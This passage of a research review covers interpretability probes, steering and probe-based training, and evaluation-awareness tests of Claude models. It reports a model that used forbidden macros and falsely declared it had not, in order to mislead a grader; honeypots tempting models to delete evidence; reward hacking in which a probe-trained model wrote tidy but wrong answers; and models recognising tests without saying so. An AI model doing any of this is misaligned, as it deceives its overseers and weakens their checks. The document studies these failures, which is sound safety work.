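Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested both sufficiency and necessity. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active on only one group. One feature was active on unknown names of all four kinds, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

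On 100 questions about unknown names, amplifying this feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous player. Amplifying the feature for known names slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

To test whether the feature is necessary for refusal, Ferrando and colleagues removed its direction from each row of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, using the same formula that removes a direction from an activation. No layer can then add anything along the direction, so later layers can't restore it. Refusals fell sharply. This result is especially useful because the steering vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, and a change that large might have effects that never occur in normal use. Removing the direction doesn't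 require such a large change.

The experiments also showed part of the mechanism. In later layers, some attention heads copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar. Few experiments in this area link a direction to a specific later step.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also concern refusal rather than accuracy, since suppressing the unknown-name feature makes a model answer more questions without giving it the missing facts. The researchers found a different feature that predicted chat models' wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, but they did not show that this feature causes the errors.

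### Neurons linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They trained a logistic regression on the contributions of all feed-forward neurons, with an L1 penalty, which drives most of the weights to zero. The neurons that remained made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total in each of six models. In Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using these neurons identified hallucinations on TriviaQA with 83.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.2 per cent for one using the same number of random neurons. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons did worse than random ones.

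The researchers then multiplied the activations of the neurons with positive weights by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and obey harmful instructions. This compliance did not always increase steadily with the factor, and the increase was smaller on average in the larger models. Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply. The experiment is evidence that the neurons affect compliance, but it doesn't show that switching them off makes answers to ordinary factual questions more accurate.

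Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on two smaller models. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.811 for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. The table gives accuracy after they changed the selected neurons and after they suppressed random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
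|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, but it lowered accuracy slightly in both models, as did doubling their activations. Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect, because it was statistically significant compared with the unmodified model. But changing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large in Gemma, and in MedGemma it raised accuracy by more than the selected neurons lowered it. The test also doesn't exactly repeat the one by Gao and colleagues, who changed only the neurons that predicted hallucination. Cavus and colleagues changed every selected neuron, including any that predicted correct answers.

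The selected neurons were also not unique. Of the 22 that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that weren't selected, and none was selected for all three sets. This is a known weakness of the L1 penalty. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 2 on one of them gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on each, and the L1 penalty is 2 either way. The method may choose one neuron and ignore an equally good substitute, so a short list of predictive neurons doesn't show that the model stores the information only there.

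### What each result supports as an explanation

| Signal | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Error direction in *Detection Without Correction* | Activations carry some information about errors, but one simple form of steering does not correct them |
| Truth directions in attention heads | Changing them is sufficient to make some answers more truthful |
| Confidence vector in Gemma 3 27B | Changing it is sufficient to alter abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone |
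| Unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B | It is sufficient for many refusals and necessary for many of them |
| Hallucination neurons | They predict errors and can affect compliance, but nobody has shown that they cause false answers |

Only the unknown-name feature has evidence for all three claims, and the explanation covers only one kind of refusal in a small model. Removing a direction also shows only that it is necessary for some outputs of the model as it stands. The model could still produce the same behaviour another way on other prompts.

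A successful filter is evidence only that the signal contains information about the behaviour. In the opening example, a filter that used x₃ would predict every refusal, even though x₃ has no effect on what the model does.

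## What happens when a model is trained on its internal signals?

Filtering and steering don't change a model's weights, so a developer who discovers that a signal is misleading can stop using it. Training changes the weights, and it can also change what the signal means. If a developer penalises high scores on a deception probe, the scores may fall because the model deceives less, or because it has learned to deceive without raising the score. In the second case, the model still deceives, and the developer has lost one way of detecting it.

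Training a model on its internal signals can make those signals unreliable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", but some attempts at it have worked.

### Rewarding corrections with probes

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. Checking every claim by web search during training would be too slow and expensive, so they trained the probes to predict the result of each check.

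The first step is to find the claims. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used web search to check about 5 million claims in the answers. It found that 65 per cent were supported and 23 per cent were unsupported, and it could not settle the rest. One probe learned from this data where each claim begins and ends.

A second probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the system shows the model the passage in a separate context and asks it to keep, retract or correct the claim. The original Gemma did this poorly, keeping false claims 39 per cent of the time and succeeding in only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections.

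Two more probes grade the model's response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They were trained on about 660,000 attempts that Gemini had graded. The system uses the probe's score as the reward, but multiplies it by 0.65 for retractions because they are easier to learn. Vague replies get a reward of 0, and unreadable ones get −0.2. Another adjustment keeps the mix near 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

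Suppose the model makes four attempts at one claim: a correction with a probe score of 0.8, a retraction with a score of 0.9, a vague reply and an unreadable one. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.585, 0 and −0.2, which average 0.30. Training makes the two attempts above that average more likely and the two below it less likely. The real system makes 32 attempts per claim and updates the weights 360 times.

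The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text written by the student, the model in training. The student therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by changing what it writes. It could still write text that scores better than it deserves.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations. The counts below, averaged over their three training runs, break this down.

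| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | another 35% |
| After counting what the corrections repaired | 7.4 | another 13% |

The largest part comes from placing corrections and retractions in the answer while the model is still writing. The model then builds less on its earlier mistakes and may also become more careful. The last row counts the 3.1 false claims per answer that the system repaired as gains, and the 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed or withdrew as losses. Anyone who ran the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 per cent.

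Much of the benefit doesn't require training. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma had 31 per cent fewer hallucinations by the same measure. Most of that reduction came from the effect of the corrections on later text, which prevented about a quarter of the original hallucinations, according to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work. The trained system also picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction, but this explains little of its lead, since with a single attempt it still had about 57 per cent fewer hallucinations.

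Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the data behind the reward probes. This reached 39 per cent in one run, so reinforcement learning with the probes added something. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded the model with Gemma's own written judgements instead of probe scores, and it hallucinated more.

### Did the probes stay accurate?

The monitoring probes mostly stayed accurate. They detected 62 per cent of false claims in the original model's answers and 61 per cent in the trained model's. When the text included corrections, the share detected fell from 62 to 56 per cent. About 85 per cent of the claims the probes flagged in these corrected texts were false.

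For the reward probes, the researchers selected among attempts using either the trained model's activations or the frozen model's. Both methods resolved about 55 per cent of the false claims that the monitor caught. This is encouraging but not a sensitive test, because a single attempt without selection resolved 52 per cent.

Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims, a drawback that the headline figure partly hides. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it 29 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The trained model almost never did, probably because the reward rules give no credit for keeping a claim. It learned to abandon whatever the monitor flags, which is harmless only while the monitor is usually right.

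The other side effects were small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and most other test scores barely changed. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. In one case, the model withdrew its claim to know a real court case and then kept interrupting itself.

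The same Gemini pipeline that labelled the training data also measured the improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but any systematic error in Gemini's fact-checking would affect the training and the test in the same way.

The claimed saving is also smaller than it looks. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,800 with probes and $344,000 with Gemini, but the probe figure leaves out the labels the probes needed. At the same price per search, the labels would cost nearly $60,000, though a developer pays for them only once and can reuse the probes.

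### Preference training and fine-tuning against toxicity

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of training a model on a probe. The model was Gemma 3 1B before any alignment training, and the prompts were toxic comments from an online forum.

In the first method, the model writes five answers to each comment, and a toxicity probe picks the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In the baseline, a text classifier replaces the probe.

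The second method is supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments themselves, which might be useful for learning facts from an unfiltered forum without picking up its tone. The loss is

L = L_text + λ·p(h),

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, p(h) is the probe's estimate that the activation h is toxic, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

After training the model, the researchers tested probes they had not used during training. They also trained new probes from scratch on the changed model.

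| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, separate probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The untrained model gave toxic answers 22 or 23 per cent of the time. DPO with a probe reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO with the classifier, but left the remaining toxicity easier to detect. Fine-tuning with a probe barely limited the rise in toxicity and did not make it easier to detect. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty.

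Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favors keeping the features that distinguish good answers from bad ones, whereas fine-tuning lets the model lower the probe's score directly. A simpler difference is that in DPO, the probe scored the original model's answers once, before training began, so changes in the student's activations could not affect those scores. That doesn't explain why the probe did better than the classifier, whose choices were also fixed in advance.

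These results are tentative. The researchers ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between 38 and 35 per cent is three answers. They used the same classifier to measure toxicity and to choose the answers for the DPO baseline, which favours that baseline. Wehner and Fritz add that they can't tell whether DPO removed toxic reasoning or only made the model's text politer.

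### A near-perfect probe that ruined the model

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, reports a much clearer failure. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to solve number puzzles that require combining three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Software can check the answers exactly. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.982.

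Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55 to 67 per cent. The probe's score then became the only reward for 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The results of the exact check were recorded but not used for training.

| Round | Average probe score | Average score on the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
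| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Nothing looked wrong for the first 20 rounds, but by the end the model was much worse at the task despite earning nearly the highest possible reward. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong almost immediately.

The probe had a confound because correct answers in its training data tended to come with tidy, step-by-step reasoning. In the second run, the model learned to write in this style every time, whether or not the arithmetic was correct. The correlation between the style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but the probe kept giving high scores. An AUROC measured on the original model's answers did not reveal the problem, because that model rarely wrote wrong answers in this style.

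Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training made the probe's direction causal. Steering along it had no clear effect on the original model. On the damaged model, it gave 25.3 per cent correct answers, compared with 17.0 per cent for a random direction. But the damaged model got 23.7 per cent without any steering, so most of the gap comes from the harm done by the random direction. The gap is also only eight answers out of 97 test cases, which could easily be chance.

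Two designs that limited the probe's influence did not collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1 even if the probe gave it a perfect score. The other used the probe to choose which four of eight attempts to learn from, and let the exact check set the reward. Neither clearly improved accuracy over training on the exact check alone. Both also require a reliable external check, and a developer who has one needs a probe much less.

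### Confidence as the reward

A model's confidence is an even cheaper reward, because it needs neither labels nor a probe. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on self-certainty, the score that Kang and colleagues had used for best-of-N. Their method, Intuitor, samples seven solutions to each maths problem and gives solution i the advantage

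Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean(u)) / std(u),

where uᵢ is its self-certainty and the mean and standard deviation cover all seven. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The right answer never enters the calculation.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 maths problems. The last two columns are for tests of writing code and predicting its output.

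| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training the model on self-certainty, a measure of its own confidence, worked nearly as well as training it on the true answers for maths, and better for code. A smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on GSM8K, but before training it had mostly produced repetitive text. The model probably didn't learn much new mathematics this way, and seems instead to have learned to use abilities it already had.

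A later paper, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), explains both the gains and their limit by arguing that all rewards of this kind sharpen the model's existing preferences. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60 per cent of the time and one wrong answer the other 40 per cent, and each round of training triples the odds of the more common answer. After two rounds, the model gives the right answer 93 per cent of the time. If the wrong answer starts at 60 per cent instead, the right one falls from 40 per cent to 7 per cent.

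If the right answer is the more common one on seven problems out of ten, training raises average accuracy from 54 per cent towards 70, the score majority voting would have reached without training. If the right answer is more common on only three of the ten, accuracy falls from 46 per cent towards 30, while the model grows more confident throughout.

In experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy rose and then fell with every such reward. The method affected when accuracy collapsed, but the timing depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched the correctness of its answers. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. He and colleagues therefore see a use for these rewards in test-time training, where a model trains briefly on the questions it has to answer.

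*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to offer an explanation for why accuracy later falls, rather than levelling off at the majority-vote ceiling as it would if each problem were sharpened separately. Problems share the same weights, so reinforcing an answer to one also affects the others, and a common bias can spread through all of them. In runs that collapse, the model's self-assessment rises to 0.999 while accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, which is higher if the model starts out more confident in the right answers. A bonus for keeping answers varied across problems counteracts the effect.

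*Two is better than one* (2026) tries to make the reward more stable by combining one for the final answer with one for the whole text. It scales them separately so that the more variable one doesn't dominate. It reports better results than single rewards on five maths and two coding benchmarks, with no collapse when training continued. Both rewards still come from the model, so a shared and confident error could score well on both.

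*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct answers causes overconfidence similar to that caused by confidence rewards. Unless the training also rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct solution. That is fine for the training problems, but the model can then be equally certain, and wrong, on unfamiliar ones.

### Persona vectors

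An internal signal can also guide training without being the reward. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They took the model's average activations on answers to prompts that encourage a trait and subtracted its average activations on answers to prompts that discourage it. They found that when fine-tuning strengthens a trait, the model's activations usually shift along that trait's vector. This strengthening can happen even when the training data doesn't openly show the trait. For example, fine-tuning on flawed answers to maths problems can make a model more malicious.

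The first use is to filter the training data. For each example, the developer computes

ΔP = (h_data − h_own)·v,

where v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, h_data is the average activation over the answer in the dataset, and h_own is the average over the answer the model would have written itself. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), h_data = (3.8, 3.4) and h_own = (2, 1). The projections are 5 and 2, so ΔP is 3, and training on this example would probably strengthen the trait. The developer can remove the examples with the highest values, or discard a whole dataset if its average is high.

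The comparison with the model's own answer matters because a request for a villain's speech produces a high projection whoever writes the speech. If the model would have written much the same speech, training on it changes little. Generating an answer to every prompt takes most of the method's compute.

The second use, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward. In the example, fitting the data requires a projection of 5, and the model's natural value is 2. Ordinary training would change the weights to make up the difference of 3. If steering supplies the 3, training doesn't need to change the weights in that direction, and the projection returns to about 2 when steering stops. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that this limited unwanted traits while doing less damage to general ability than steering against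 the trait after training.

Neither data filtering nor preventative steering rewards the model for a low score on the trait vector. Filtering happens before training, and preventative steering keeps the ordinary loss, so the model is under little pressure to break the link between the vector and the trait. Both methods still require a developer to think of the trait in advance, and filtering will remove the wrong examples if the vector also tracks something else.

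### What separates success from failure

| Signal | What it read during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction and retraction probes | A frozen copy of the original model | Fewer hallucinations, and the probes still worked |
| Toxicity probe with DPO | The original model's answers, scored once | Less toxicity, which stayed detectable |
| Toxicity probe in the loss | The student's own activations | Little benefit |
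| Correctness probe as the only reward | A copy of the student, updated each round | Collapse |
| Self-certainty and similar rewards | The student's own probabilities | Gains, then often collapse |

In the table, training went better when the model being trained could not change what the signal read. But no experiment here varied only this factor. The models, tasks and algorithms all differ, and Goodfire's learning rate was a tenth of the student project's. Probe accuracy doesn't explain the results, since the correctness probe that ruined a model had an AUROC of 0.982, while Goodfire's probe for false claims had 0.94.

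A frozen copy can't be the whole explanation either, because the failure on number puzzles came largely from the text the model wrote, and a frozen copy would have read the same polished but wrong solutions. The examples used to train the probe may matter just as much. Goodfire's correction probe learned from hundreds of thousands of attempts, of which 73 per cent tried to fix the error and failed. Good and bad corrections had much the same form, so a correction could not earn a high score through form alone. The puzzle probe had few examples of careful-looking reasoning with a wrong answer, and Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest adding more.

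The more successful designs also included other terms in the reward. Goodfire's system penalised unreadable text and large departures from a reference version of the model, and it used the probe for a narrow question about one claim at a time. The earlier method, which taught a model to state a probe's score, was narrower still because it changed only the stated confidence. Rewarding a model for sounding correct over a whole solution leaves much more room for error.

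In the collapses, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. Researchers in the puzzle experiments detected the fall only because they also ran an exact check that was not part of the reward. Where no such check exists, a developer can have people or a separate system assess a sample of outputs throughout training, and stop when the reward keeps rising but the assessments no longer improve.

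## What do these methods contribute to checking a model's alignment?

A company that deploys a model wants to keep harmful outputs away from people. It also wants to know whether the model would behave well when its input doesn't look like a test, which is a question about the model's alignment. A filter can block harmful outputs without showing whether the model is aligned.

Suppose two models write software. Model A never adds a hidden flaw to its code. Model B does so in one task in 1,000, and a filter catches 98 per cent of the flaws. In a million tasks, model B adds 1,000 flaws and 20 get past the filter, so the two models look almost the same to users. If both switch to a programming language in which the filter catches only 10 per cent of flaws, 900 of model B's 1,000 flaws get through, while model A still adds none.

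The filter's log is some evidence about the model, since a log of 980 confirmed flaws would be alarming. But a short log could mean either that the model rarely misbehaves or that the filter misses most misbehavior. When a filter flags requests for weapons advice, its log mostly reflects what users ask for.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Developers often study alignment by placing a model in simulated situations where it could do harm. The results are hard to interpret if the model recognises the simulation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the simulations, developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent. In real use, where the model hardly ever suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10 per cent.

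Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness.

Discarding responses in which a model mentions being tested helps only if models mention the tests they recognise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When researchers asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0 per cent to 2.3 per cent, so anyone who read only the responses would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. The main argument for using activations in alignment checks is that they may contain information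 the text leaves out.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress the model's recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour got worse. The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as having an ordinary conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest effect that left the text coherent, and they excluded garbled responses.

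The main test used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, company emails reveal that a scan will soon uncover the model's misconduct, but the model can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

| Test | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
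|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but suppressing most of them had little or no effect on its actions. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some vectors suppressed it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that only part of the improvement during training came from evaluation awareness.

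Suppression also changed the model's behaviour in longer simulated audits. In one, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. Without steering, it called the situation a test and refused. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept production going and treated the illnesses as acceptable. The steered model mostly followed harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic points out that the model need not be deceptive to produce these results, because recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

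The same system card describes another way to look for unstated recognition, which uses the model's logits. At each step, the researchers replaced them with

logits(new) + α · [logits(new) − logits(old)],

where "old" is an earlier model. With α = 1, a token whose logit rose from 1.0 in Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.5 in Sonnet 4.5 gets a logit of 2.0. Exaggerating the difference in this way made the model mention tests more often and earlier in its responses. In one example, only the exaggerated version mentioned a test. This suggests that the ordinary model's probabilities already leaned that way, although exaggeration could also turn a trivial difference into a visible one.

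### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real life than in tests, or that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz says it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

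The results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal representations. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. These experiments have not uncovered a model that behaves well only because it expects a test.

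### Does suppression reveal bad behaviour or cause it?

Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 along ten random sparse autoencoder features to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Steering with these features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, which is good evidence that disturbance alone does not explain the results. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic matched the random features' lengths only to those of the other sparse autoencoder features.

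Comparison with a random feature also can't establish whether a vector represents only test recognition. If the vector also represents general caution, suppressing it removes caution the model would have in real use. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. An overlap with general caution seems more plausible for "fake or suspicious content", because recognising suspicious content helps a model refuse scams in real use as well as in tests.

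Anthropic notes that steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. In the honeypot with the maintenance window, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic says this is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered honeypot responses from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that never mentioned a test. In these, the activations of four of the features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. The features may therefore play some part in ordinary responses, but they explain little of the variation in behaviour.

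A stronger check is to steer a model that researchers have trained to behave differently in tests. Hua and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during tests but not in deployment, and steering it towards deployment made it add fewer type hints. Because the researchers knew how the model should behave in deployment, they could tell that steering had moved it in the right direction.

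Donnelly and colleagues used one of Hua's vectors on a model of their own. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol.

| Prompts | Unsteered | Steered towards deployment | Told that it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
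| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol on harmful requests but left it on most exam questions. Steering can therefore make a model stop talking about tests while it still recognises them. If that happened in an audit, the model might behave well only because it recognised the test, and the audit would underestimate the problem. A sentence in the prompt worked much better here, but a model that has learned to distrust such statements might ignore it.

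### Turning activations into text

To use suppression or persona vectors, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which instead generate a text description of whatever an activation contains.

An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short explanation z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

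‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a few sentences in place of the list of feature values.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

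This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers also tested for a code by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

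An NLA can suggest hypotheses that researchers then confirm with other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's explanations mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

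A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview bears more directly on alignment. The model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it had not. According to the NLA, the model treated this line as a way to mislead the grader, but its written output contained no such reasoning.

### How often did Claude recognise a test without mentioning it?

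To measure unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each. They counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. An automated grader made these judgements and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 explanations.

By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent on only one evaluation, in which the model can blackmail an engineer. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives rates of 26 per cent for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

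These percentages depend on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, about 5 per cent of responses would count as aware. The researchers took their 5 per cent threshold from real coding sessions, of which the NLA flagged 2 in 50. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. An evaluation at 6 or 7 per cent may therefore be no different from ordinary use, though the results for SWE-bench Verified are harder to dismiss.

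Since nobody can observe directly whether the model recognised a test, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use. It also rose on all six evaluations they tried when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a chemist's request for help, the measure stayed the same or fell on every one, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

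The steering check provides weaker evidence than it appears to because the steering vectors came from prompts that mention testing, so the NLA may simply be describing what the researchers added. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem but also removes the exam format. An explanation may refer to a test because the text looks like one, though the grader was supposed to ignore descriptions of format. Together, the checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but not treating it as the probability that the model recognised a particular test.

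A simpler option is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not put together earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie. But the NLA's explanations often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, and further training did not make them less common. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that appeared at several tokens were also more reliable.

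These checks may also be unable to catch some mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to Anthropic's use of evaluators from the same model family, since their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The concern also applies to an NLA, because both of its parts begin as copies of the model under study and another Claude model wrote their first training examples.

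### Labels for hidden aims

A harmfulness probe can be trained on examples that people have labelled, but nobody has a collection of activations labelled "recognised the test" or "secretly pursuing another aim". Researchers training deception probes have the same problem and often use a substitute label, such as the source of each prompt.

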